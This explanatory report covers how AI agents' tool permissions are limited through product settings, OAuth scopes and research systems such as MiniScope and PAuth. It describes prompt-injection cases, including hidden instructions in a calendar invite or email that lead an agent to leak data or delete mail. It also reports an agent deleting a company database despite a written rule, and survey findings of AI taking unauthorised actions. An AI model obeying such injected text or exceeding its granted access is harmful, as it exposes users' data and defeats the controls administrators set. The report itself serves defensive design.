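Individual plans have no administrator, so users choose their own settings. Claude users add their own connectors and can make Claude ask before it uses a particular tool. Free accounts can have only one custom connector. ChatGPT users can set a default permission level for all apps and a different level for each connected account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* notes that an approval prompt may offer personal users "Always allow", which stops further prompts for supported actions. Members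 of company workspaces do not get that option.

### The administrator allows reading, but the user grants writing

Suppose an administrator blocks all the writing tools in the connector for the company's file service. An employee connects Claude to the service and approves both `files:read` and `files:write`, perhaps because the consent screen has no checkboxes. The employee then asks Claude to correct a date in a contract.

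Anthropic's software hides blocked tools from the model, so Claude replies that it has no tool for the task. The file service never receives a request to edit the contract. With the equivalent setting in ChatGPT, OpenAI's software would prevent the edit.

The token still has both scopes. If the employee may edit the contract and the file service has no rule against it, the limits are:

G = {read, write}

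T = {read}

E inside Claude = G ∩ T = {read}

E with the same token elsewhere = G = {read, write}

An administrator chose the restriction, but it belongs to T because the operator's product enforces it. Outside Claude, anyone with the token could edit the contract and every other file the employee can edit. Claude connects to remote services from Anthropic's cloud, so an employee would not normally handle the token. A thief would more likely get it by breaking into the operator's systems, as apparently happened at Context.ai.

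The restriction also applies only to the company's Claude organisation. The employee could connect the same file account to a personal Claude account and get a second token with write access. Claude Enterprise lets Owners prevent this for accounts on the company's verified email domains. OpenAI offers a similar control for 29 listed apps to Enterprise customers who request it, but that control does not end existing connections.

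### The administrator allows writing, but the user grants only reading

Now suppose the administrator allows the writing tools, but the employee grants only `files:read`. Claude can see the editing tool and calls it to correct the date. The file service rejects the call because the token lacks the necessary scope. It would do so even if the administrator had set the tool to Always allow, or if the employee had just approved this edit in Claude.

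| What the product allows | What the token allows | Who stops the edit | What the token can do elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reading and writing | Anthropic's or OpenAI's software | Read and write |
| Reading and writing | Reading | The file service | Read |

The employee can still grant more access. If the file service supports step-up authorization, the failed edit may bring up a consent screen for `files:write`. The administrator's setting in Claude would not stop the employee from clicking "Allow".

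### Making the token match the setting

OpenAI describes the service's approval, the token's scopes and ChatGPT's action settings as separate checks. Changing when ChatGPT asks for approval does not withdraw access a user has already granted. An administrator who wants read-only tokens therefore has to deal with the service as well.

ChatGPT's Microsoft apps make this easier. Before an administrator approves ChatGPT's permissions in Entra, ChatGPT lists each one with the actions that need it. The administrator can remove a permission only by disabling every action that needs it, including actions in other Microsoft apps covered by the same request. A company that doesn't want ChatGPT to send mail can disable the sending actions before approval, which leaves the permission to send mail out of the request.

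The order matters because Entra's confirmation screen has no checkboxes, so the Entra administrator must accept or cancel the whole request. If the company disables the actions after approving the permission, someone will normally have to remove the permission in Entra too. ChatGPT's label "Approved" means only that the last approval completed through ChatGPT included the permission, which Entra may no longer grant.

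With other services, the employee may have to disconnect the app, revoke its grant at the service and connect again with fewer scopes. This works only if the service offers a read-only scope and lets the employee choose it.

### Three places for a read-only rule

A company can put a read-only rule in the model's instructions, the product's tool settings or the token's scopes.

| Where the rule is | Who can change it | What can defeat it |
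|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Whoever can edit them, such as the operator or an agent's builder | The model ignores the rule or follows a conflicting instruction in a document |
| The product's tool settings | The administrator, or the user on an individual plan | Someone uses the token outside the product, or a writing tool has a read-only label |
| The token's scopes | The user or administrator who gives consent | Someone grants more access, the agent finds another credential, or the service fails to check the scopes |

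Instructions are the weakest of these because they work only if the model follows them every time. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could later quote a written rule against destructive commands.

A tool setting works even if the model does not follow instructions, but it depends on the product correctly identifying which tools can write. Anthropic notes that most custom connectors do not label their read-only tools. In Cowork, a Claude product for longer tasks, Claude treats an unlabelled tool as one that might write, which is safe but causes unnecessary prompts. Labelling a writing tool as read-only would be a more serious mistake, because the tool could get past a rule that relies on the label. An administrator can check for this by trying to change a test file through the connector.

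The token's scopes are the best place to set the basic limit, because they also restrict anyone who steals the token. But scopes may be too broad to express every restriction the company wants. In ChatGPT Enterprise, an administrator can block particular shared drives in Google Drive, or exclude email with a chosen sensitivity label, even if the token covers them. However, the Drive control cannot exclude a single folder, and the email control does not check the labels of attached files. A company can combine a read-only token with these restrictions.

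### What approval of each action adds

A user consents to scopes before knowing exactly what the agent will do with them, but an approval prompt appears once the agent has chosen an action. An employee who gave ChatGPT permission to send mail can therefore still stop it from sending a contract to the wrong client months later. If the proposed action has nothing to do with the employee's request, the employee can also tell from the prompt that the agent is following a malicious instruction in a document.

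ChatGPT has four approval levels:

- **Always ask** requires approval even for reading.
- **Allow read actions** requires approval only for changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions** lets ChatGPT make some changes without asking. Riskier ones may need approval, or ChatGPT may refuse them. This is the default if no other policy applies.
- **Allow all actions** removes the prompts for supported actions. It is available only for some individual apps and accounts, not in the standard setting for a whole workspace.

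OpenAI's examples of actions that may need further review include sending messages, deleting files, changing who can see something and making purchases. But by default, OpenAI's software determines which actions are risky. An administrator who wants a person to approve every change can choose "Allow read actions" or "Always ask".

In Claude, members must approve every call to a tool set to Needs approval, and they cannot turn the prompts off. In Cowork, members also have to confirm each write by default, even if the tool is set to Always allow. Only a separate organisation-wide setting can lift this requirement.

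Prompts work only if people read them, and participants in Yan's experiment approved many actions they had never requested. The prompts also appear only in the product, so a thief who uses the token elsewhere never sees one.

A service can avoid the second problem by asking for confirmation itself. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes plugins (packages that can include apps) for trading assets. Users must confirm each trade separately in a process the financial provider controls, and an approval saved in ChatGPT does not count. If the provider requires this confirmation for every trade, a stolen token is not enough to make a trade.

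### Agents that run without anyone watching

ChatGPT users can create tasks that start when an event occurs, such as an email arriving. If a task reaches an action that needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews the action. This prevents unwanted actions, but a task meant to answer customers overnight might send nothing until morning.

OpenAI also offers workspace agents, which an employee can build, share with colleagues and run on a schedule. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, these agents ask before every write by default. For some apps, the builder can choose "Never ask" or decide separately for each kind of write.

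One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that prepares for sales meetings every weekday. It reads Google Calendar, saves briefs in SharePoint and emails a summary through Gmail. If each write needs approval, the agent can't finish until someone responds. The builder can turn approval off, but then nobody checks the email before it goes out. A stranger who sends a calendar invitation with hidden instructions might then get the agent to email them company information.

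The builder can reduce this risk with an action constraint, such as letting the agent email only addresses at the company's domain. The builder describes the restriction in ordinary language, and ChatGPT turns it into a rule for the builder to check. Administrators can also set such constraints for a whole workspace, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026).

A constraint limits what the agent can ask an app to do, but it does not filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". A search for something else can still return an email that contains the word.

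The approval levels an administrator sets for ChatGPT conversations do not apply to workspace agents. Even if a company requires approval for every write in conversations, an agent can write without approval if its builder chose "Never ask". The administrator can prevent this by disabling the app's write actions for the workspace, and can also limit who may build and publish agents.

A workspace agent can use each person's own account or a shared one. OpenAI requires shared connections for agents in Slack because Slack cannot pause a run while someone signs in. If the builder connects a personal account, the agent may give colleagues files that only the builder is allowed to open. OpenAI recommends using a service account, which is an account created for software, and giving it only the access the agent needs.

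In Slack, Claude can also use a connector that a person has already set up when a task needs one of that person's own tools, such as a calendar. Anthropic says Claude asks the person before it starts doing so. The person's own rights still limit what Claude can reach. But the person has to be available to answer, so this does not solve the problem for a scheduled agent.

### A survey of agents acting without human approval

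In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier (Zorz, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, October 2026). Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Illumio sponsored the survey, whose respondents came from 10 markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). Illumio sells software that limits which systems on a network can communicate, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

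The 70% figure doesn't show how much freedom the agents have. A company that lets AI close routine support tickets counts the same as one that lets it change a live database. Fewer respondents were comfortable with specific high-risk tasks. For example, 29% would let AI deploy code changes without supervision, and 26% would let it grant or revoke access permissions.

In the survey, 76% of organisations also reported an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, a figure that includes cases where AI only recommended something risky. About a quarter said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action, and a similar share said it had accessed data it should not have.

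Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported on a separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers, in which more than half said their AI could act on its own. The two surveys covered different things, so their figures do not show a trend.

In Illumio's survey, 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Only 25% named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent needs, and nobody wants to disrupt a useful tool. He said companies therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

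Anthropic's course for administrators recommends the opposite order for most organisations, starting with read-only connectors and allowing writes once a team has shown it needs them. Adding access later doesn't disrupt members' work, but removing it breaks the workflows they have built.

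## MiniScope and PAuth: working out the permissions a task needs

An employee asks an assistant to email a signed contract to a client's lawyer. In Microsoft 365 the assistant needs the `Mail.Send` scope, which also lets it send any other message to anyone in the employee's name. The scope covers a kind of action, but the task needs only one action, with a particular recipient and attachment. Adding scopes would not solve the problem, because an employee who writes to 200 people and has 1,000 files can combine one recipient with one attachment in 200,000 ways.

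A phone app comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it requests. *Ajar* (2026) points out that no manifest exists for a task given to an agent. Two research systems therefore work out the permissions when the task arrives. MiniScope looks for the smallest set of existing scopes that the agent's plan requires. PAuth has each service compare the contents of a call with the wording of the task.

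### How MiniScope chooses scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses. It starts from each service's public documentation, which shows the API methods that every OAuth scope allows. MiniScope groups the methods by scope and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If O(s) is the set of methods that scope s allows, then s₁ sits below s₂ when

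O(s₁) ⊂ O(s₂)

Scopes that allow exactly the same methods share a place in the hierarchy. Scope names are a poor guide to where they belong in it. In Google Calendar, for example, `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly`, but the second allows more methods.

The obvious way to choose scopes is to take the narrowest one for each call. This can grant too much, because several scopes may allow the same method, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. Suppose an employee wants to know when the next client meeting is and which time zone the calendar uses. The agent plans one call for each, and an invented calendar service offers four scopes:

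| Scope | Methods it allows | Lists events? | Reads the time zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `events.read` | 3 | yes | no |
| `settings.read` | 3 | no | yes |
| `overview.read` | 4 | yes | yes |
| `calendar` | 20 | yes | yes |

MiniScope treats the choice as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which each scope is either in (x = 1) or out (x = 0). It minimises

Σ cost(s) · xₛ

on condition that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. The narrowest scope for each call gives `events.read` and `settings.read`, which cost 3 + 3 = 6. The single scope `overview.read` costs 4 and `calendar` costs 20, so MiniScope chooses `overview.read`.

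### How MiniScope enforces the choice

1. The agent sends MiniScope its plan, a list of the calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope works out the scopes and compares them with those the user has already approved.
3. If any are missing, MiniScope shows them to the user with the descriptions from the service's documentation. The user can allow them once, for this session or always, or refuse.
4. The agent receives a session token, which the services themselves would not accept.
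5. For each call, MiniScope checks that the approved scopes cover it, swaps the session token for the user's real credential and forwards the call.

Scopes can pile up during a long conversation, as they do with step-up in MCP, but MiniScope discards every approval that the user did not make permanent when the session ends.

MiniScope is therefore a broker of the kind described earlier. The credential it stores may carry every scope the user has granted. MiniScope's limits are part of T, the operator's tools, so they would not apply to an intruder who stole the credential.

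Zhu and colleagues illustrate the protection with a user who asks an agent to reply to an email about next week's event. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. If the agent obeys, it adds a deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests permission to send and delete mail, and the user can notice that they never asked for a deletion. The protection depends on the user noticing this, because MiniScope takes the plan from the agent and does not compare it with what the user asked for.

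If the injected instruction had told the agent to send its reply to a stranger, MiniScope would not have flagged it, because the call uses the same method and scope whoever the recipient is. Zhu and colleagues say MiniScope's guarantees don't cover such attacks. They suggest that a later version could also check a call's arguments, such as the recipient, though this would mean more prompts.

### What the tests of MiniScope found

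The tests used the real permission structures of ten widely used applications for mail, calendars, files, chat, notes and meetings. The number of methods ranged from 32 in Notion to 247 in Slack. A language model wrote about 2,600 requests, ranging from single calls to tasks that involved three applications.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with an agent with no controls, a system that asks about each method separately, and a system in which a second language model picks the scopes. In the third system, the commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose the best set of scopes in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%.

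"Best" here means the set that MiniScope's own solver chose, so MiniScope scores 100% by definition. The size of the errors is more informative. On tasks across several applications, GPT-5's scopes allowed 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, while the weakest model, Qwen3-30B, allowed 2.19 times as many. MiniScope's scopes allowed about 30 methods on average, so GPT-5's allowed three or four more.

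The stronger argument for the solver is that it is faster and cheaper than using a model. A task across several applications took 4.91 seconds without controls, 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 20.50 seconds with GPT-5 choosing the scopes. These figures exclude the time users spend answering prompts. GPT-5 had to read the services' documentation for every such request, which added about 50,000 tokens, or $0.063, each time. The solver needs no model and can run on an ordinary computer.

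Zhu and colleagues tested user effort without human participants, by simulating three months of Gmail requests and several kinds of user. Between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on the user's habits. A cautious user simulated by a language model saw a quarter as many prompts as with method-by-method approval. Even at 18%, the studies described earlier give little reason to expect users to read the prompts carefully.

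Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on the connectors in ChatGPT and Claude. In six cases, the operator had requested more than the connector's tools needed:

| Connector | Methods allowed by the requested scopes | Methods allowed by MiniScope's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
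| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT advertised its Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but their scopes allowed changes and deletions. These findings date from 2025 and the connectors may have changed, but an operator could still run the same check before registering an application. This may be MiniScope's most practical use, since it needs no new prompts or cooperation from the service.

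### When no permission is the smallest

MiniScope's cost model counts methods, so a method that reads a file counts the same as one that deletes it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) gives an example. A program that reads the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use either of two scopes. The `bigquery` scope allows 286 methods in 10 services, some of which write data. The `cloud-platform.read-only` scope allows 565 methods in 27 services but is Google's read-only option. MiniScope's model favors `bigquery` because it allows fewer methods, but an administrator who fears damage more than disclosure would choose `cloud-platform.read-only`.

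Neither scope contains the other, so there is no single smallest scope here. Xu built tasks from groups of related methods in the tables that Microsoft and Google publish, and found such cases in 29.8% to 33.3% of the Microsoft Graph tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks. The rates for real requests may differ. A solver still returns one answer, because it ranks the options by a numerical score. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission. That would suit an administrator setting up an agent for a department better than an employee who wants to know the time of a meeting.

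The plan itself can also be wasteful, and MiniScope does not compare it with other ways of doing the task. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to start with the choice of plan. If A(π) is the permission that plan π needs and G is what the agent already has, the agent should first look for an adequate plan with

A(π) ⊆ G

and ask for more only if it finds none.

### How PAuth turns a task into rules

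*PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) bases a task's permissions on the user's words instead of the agent's plan. It treats the agent as untrusted and moves the permission check to the services. In the paper's example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, but only if the balance exceeds $1,000. Under OAuth, Chase would have to give the agent general permission to make transfers.

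1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it unnoticed.
2. A proxy program sends the text to the services, together with descriptions of all their tools.
3. At each service, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
4. Ordinary software, with no model involved, reduces this program to a slice for each of the service's tools. A slice contains only the steps that determine one call: how to compute each argument, and which conditions must hold first.
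5. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns it in an envelope, which holds the value, the expression that produced it and Citi's digital signature.
6. The agent calls Chase's transfer tool, and the proxy attaches Citi's envelope.
7. Chase checks the signature and the condition, computes the expected amount, and compares it and the recipient with those in the call.

Chase's slice, slightly simplified, is

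```
let balance = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", balance / 4)
```

If Citi's envelope contains the value 1200, the condition holds and the expected payment is

1200 / 4 = 300

Chase accepts a transfer of $300 to Citi without asking anyone. If the agent tries to send $301, or $300 to John, Chase asks the user about that specific transfer. The agent can't pass the check with an invented balance, because it can't produce Citi's signature.

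Some tasks don't contain the values that a service needs. If the user asks the agent to write to "the third email address" in a contacts file, the mail service can't determine the address from the text. It puts a placeholder that matches no real address in the slice, and asks the user when the call arrives. To avoid this interruption, the agent can look up the address first and submit a new version of the task, with the address highlighted, for the user to check and sign.

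### AuthBench

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench from AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for testing agents' security. AuthBench has 100 tasks in banking, Slack, office work, travel and shopping. The shopping tasks are new. It also has 634 calls that depart from the tasks. Some change an amount or a recipient, some use a tool that the task does not need, and others skip a condition, such as a budget limit.

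Every task comes in a refined wording that supplies any missing details. For example, one original task asks the agent to check and update the rent payment for next month, and the refined version adds that the payment should be 1200.00.

| Wording | Tasks completed without a prompt | Departing calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Refined | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

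PAuth permitted none of the calls that departed from the task. With the refined wording, it also had no false refusals. With the original wording, 29 tasks led it to prompt the user. Sharma and colleagues count this as correct behaviour because the text had left something open. But each prompt still interrupts the user, and everyday requests are probably more like the original wording than the refined one.

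If the 634 calls were independent trials, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 / 634 = 0.5%. They are not independent, since many test the same slice. The researchers also wrote the refinements and the departing calls themselves, and used mock versions of all the services. The result is good evidence that the checking works when the slice is right, but weaker evidence about how often slices would be right for thousands of users with untidy requests.

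A different benchmark, also called AuthBench, tests whether a model can infer the permissions a task needs before starting it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that leading models tested on it withheld some permissions that tasks needed and granted others that were unnecessary. PAuth gives its model the easier job of translating a precise request into code.

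Generating the code cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model and the type of task. Each service pays this cost separately because it can't rely on another service's interpretation of the text. The later steps cost almost nothing.

### Rich Authorization Requests

OAuth already has a way to ask for one particular action. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023), Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell define a field called `authorization_details`, in which a client describes what it wants in a structured form. Their main example is a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant's account. For the contract, a mail service could define a type like this:

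```json
{
  "type": "send_mail",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "to": "anna@lawfirm.example",
  "attachment": "contract-118.pdf"
}
```

The authorization server shows these details on the consent screen and makes them available to the service, which enforces them. The authorization server must refuse a request that contains a type or field it does not recognise. The user can also fill in details that the client left out. For example, if a client asks to read account information without naming an account, the user can pick the accounts on the consent screen.

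The client must know every value it supplies when it makes the request, so for the Citi payment, the agent would need consent to read the balance, then a second consent to transfer $300. Sharma and colleagues object that in a task with many steps, this amounts to confirming each call. Their other objection, that anyone who holds the resulting token can use it, is weaker because OAuth has a separate standard for tying tokens to a client's cryptographic key.

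The larger obstacle for agents is that each service defines its own types. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard gives clients no way to discover what a type should contain, so they depend on private agreements with the service. Such agreements may work for a bank and a known payment company, but they do not work for an MCP client that has just connected to a server for the first time. Zehavi, who works at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes that services publish this information in machine-readable form.

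### Who decides what an ambiguous request means

Suppose the client has two lawyers, Anna and Ben, and the employee asks the assistant to "send the contract to the lawyer". With MiniScope, the agent picks one, and the employee sees at most a request to send mail, which looks the same for either lawyer. With a Rich Authorization Request, the agent also picks, but the consent screen can show the chosen address. With PAuth, the mail service should find that the text contains no address and ask before sending the message.

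PAuth's model may also resolve an ambiguity without notifying anyone. One AuthBench task asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The slice that Sharma and colleagues print selects the first incoming payment of 10.00 among the ten most recent transactions. If two friends had each sent 10.00, the bank would accept a refund to whichever friend came first in the list, without asking the user which one they meant. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the task has one clear meaning.

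Requests also leave small side effects unstated. To score agents' unwanted actions, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses hand-written rules about which side effects are allowed. An agent that replies to an email may also mark it as read. In a calendar or ticketing system, an agent may change only what the task expressly mentions. These rules are sensible, but another designer could reasonably let an agent that fixes a problem also close the ticket.

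### When the derivation is wrong

MiniScope grants a wrong permission if the user approves a mistake in the agent's plan, and a mistake in the table of methods can have the same effect without the user's involvement. MiniScope also depends on the services' documentation and on a second table that links each MCP tool to the methods it calls. If that table lists a tool as reading files, but the tool has since gained the ability to delete them, MiniScope will still allow the agent to use it.

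Sharma and colleagues argue that mistakes in PAuth mostly cause unnecessary prompts. PAuth allows nothing without a matching rule, and a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. Their example contains a harmless mistake of this kind. A user who has moved house asks the agent to change the standing order for rent to a new landlord, but the slice printed in the paper searches for a standing order that already pays the new landlord. If the order still pays the old landlord, the user would get a prompt when the bank should have made the change without asking.

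The argument is less convincing when the mistake is easy to make. The agent and the bank may use similar models, which could misread a request in the same way. The agent would then make the call that the bank's faulty rule expects, as with the two friends. A user could also paste a hostile email into the task and sign the whole text. And the bank's model reads descriptions of other services' tools, which a malicious service could write to mislead it.

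Even a correct rule may not prevent duplicate payments. The matching that Sharma and colleagues describe checks a call's contents, so a second $300 payment to Citi would look the same as the first. Zhou and Zhang discuss this problem for purchases. When a request times out, the agent may not know whether it succeeded and may try again. Two agents that share a task may each buy the one item it called for. The service or the surrounding system has to record what has already happened and reserve part of a shared limit before each purchase.

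### What services would have to change

| | MiniScope | Rich Authorization Requests | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can limit | Scopes | Details such as a recipient or an amount | The same details, including values computed during the task |
| What determines the limit | Software, from the agent's plan | The client's request, in the service's format | The service's model, from the user's text |
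| What the user approves | Scopes, when new ones are needed | The details of each request | The text of the task, and any call that doesn't match it |
| What enforces the limit | MiniScope | The service | The service, or a proxy |
| What has to change | The agent's connection to its services | The client, the authorization server and the service | The service, and the interface in which the user signs the task |
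| Status | Research prototype | Published standard | Research prototype tested on mock services |

MiniScope is the easiest for services to adopt because it works with their existing scopes. PAuth requires the most work from them because each service would have to run a language model and trust its interpretation of customers' instructions, although Sharma and colleagues packaged it as an add-on for MCP servers that leaves existing tools unchanged. For less sensitive services, they suggest a trusted proxy that applies the same rules and then uses ordinary OAuth tokens. An attacker who broke into that proxy would again find tokens with broad scopes.

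PAuth also reduces privacy, because a service needs the text of a task to check calls against it. In the version Sharma and colleagues built, the proxy sends that text to every connected service, even those the task doesn't involve. If someone asks an agent to book a hotel and send their medical records to a specialist, the hotel's service can read about the specialist. An agent could split the request into two tasks, but the user would then have to sign both.

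No commercial service is known to have deployed MiniScope or PAuth. A bank seems the most likely first adopter, since a wrong transfer is expensive and a transfer has few important details. A bank could also begin with Rich Authorization Requests for single payments and handle computed amounts later.

None of the three gives an employer's administrator a separate role, though the service can still apply the employer's rules. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a design that does, in which the organisation sets a limit on access for each job role and forbids certain combinations of permissions. A classifier then narrows the agent's access to suit each task. If the classifier makes a mistake, an agent in the accounts department could get more access than a task needs, but never more than the limit for accounts.
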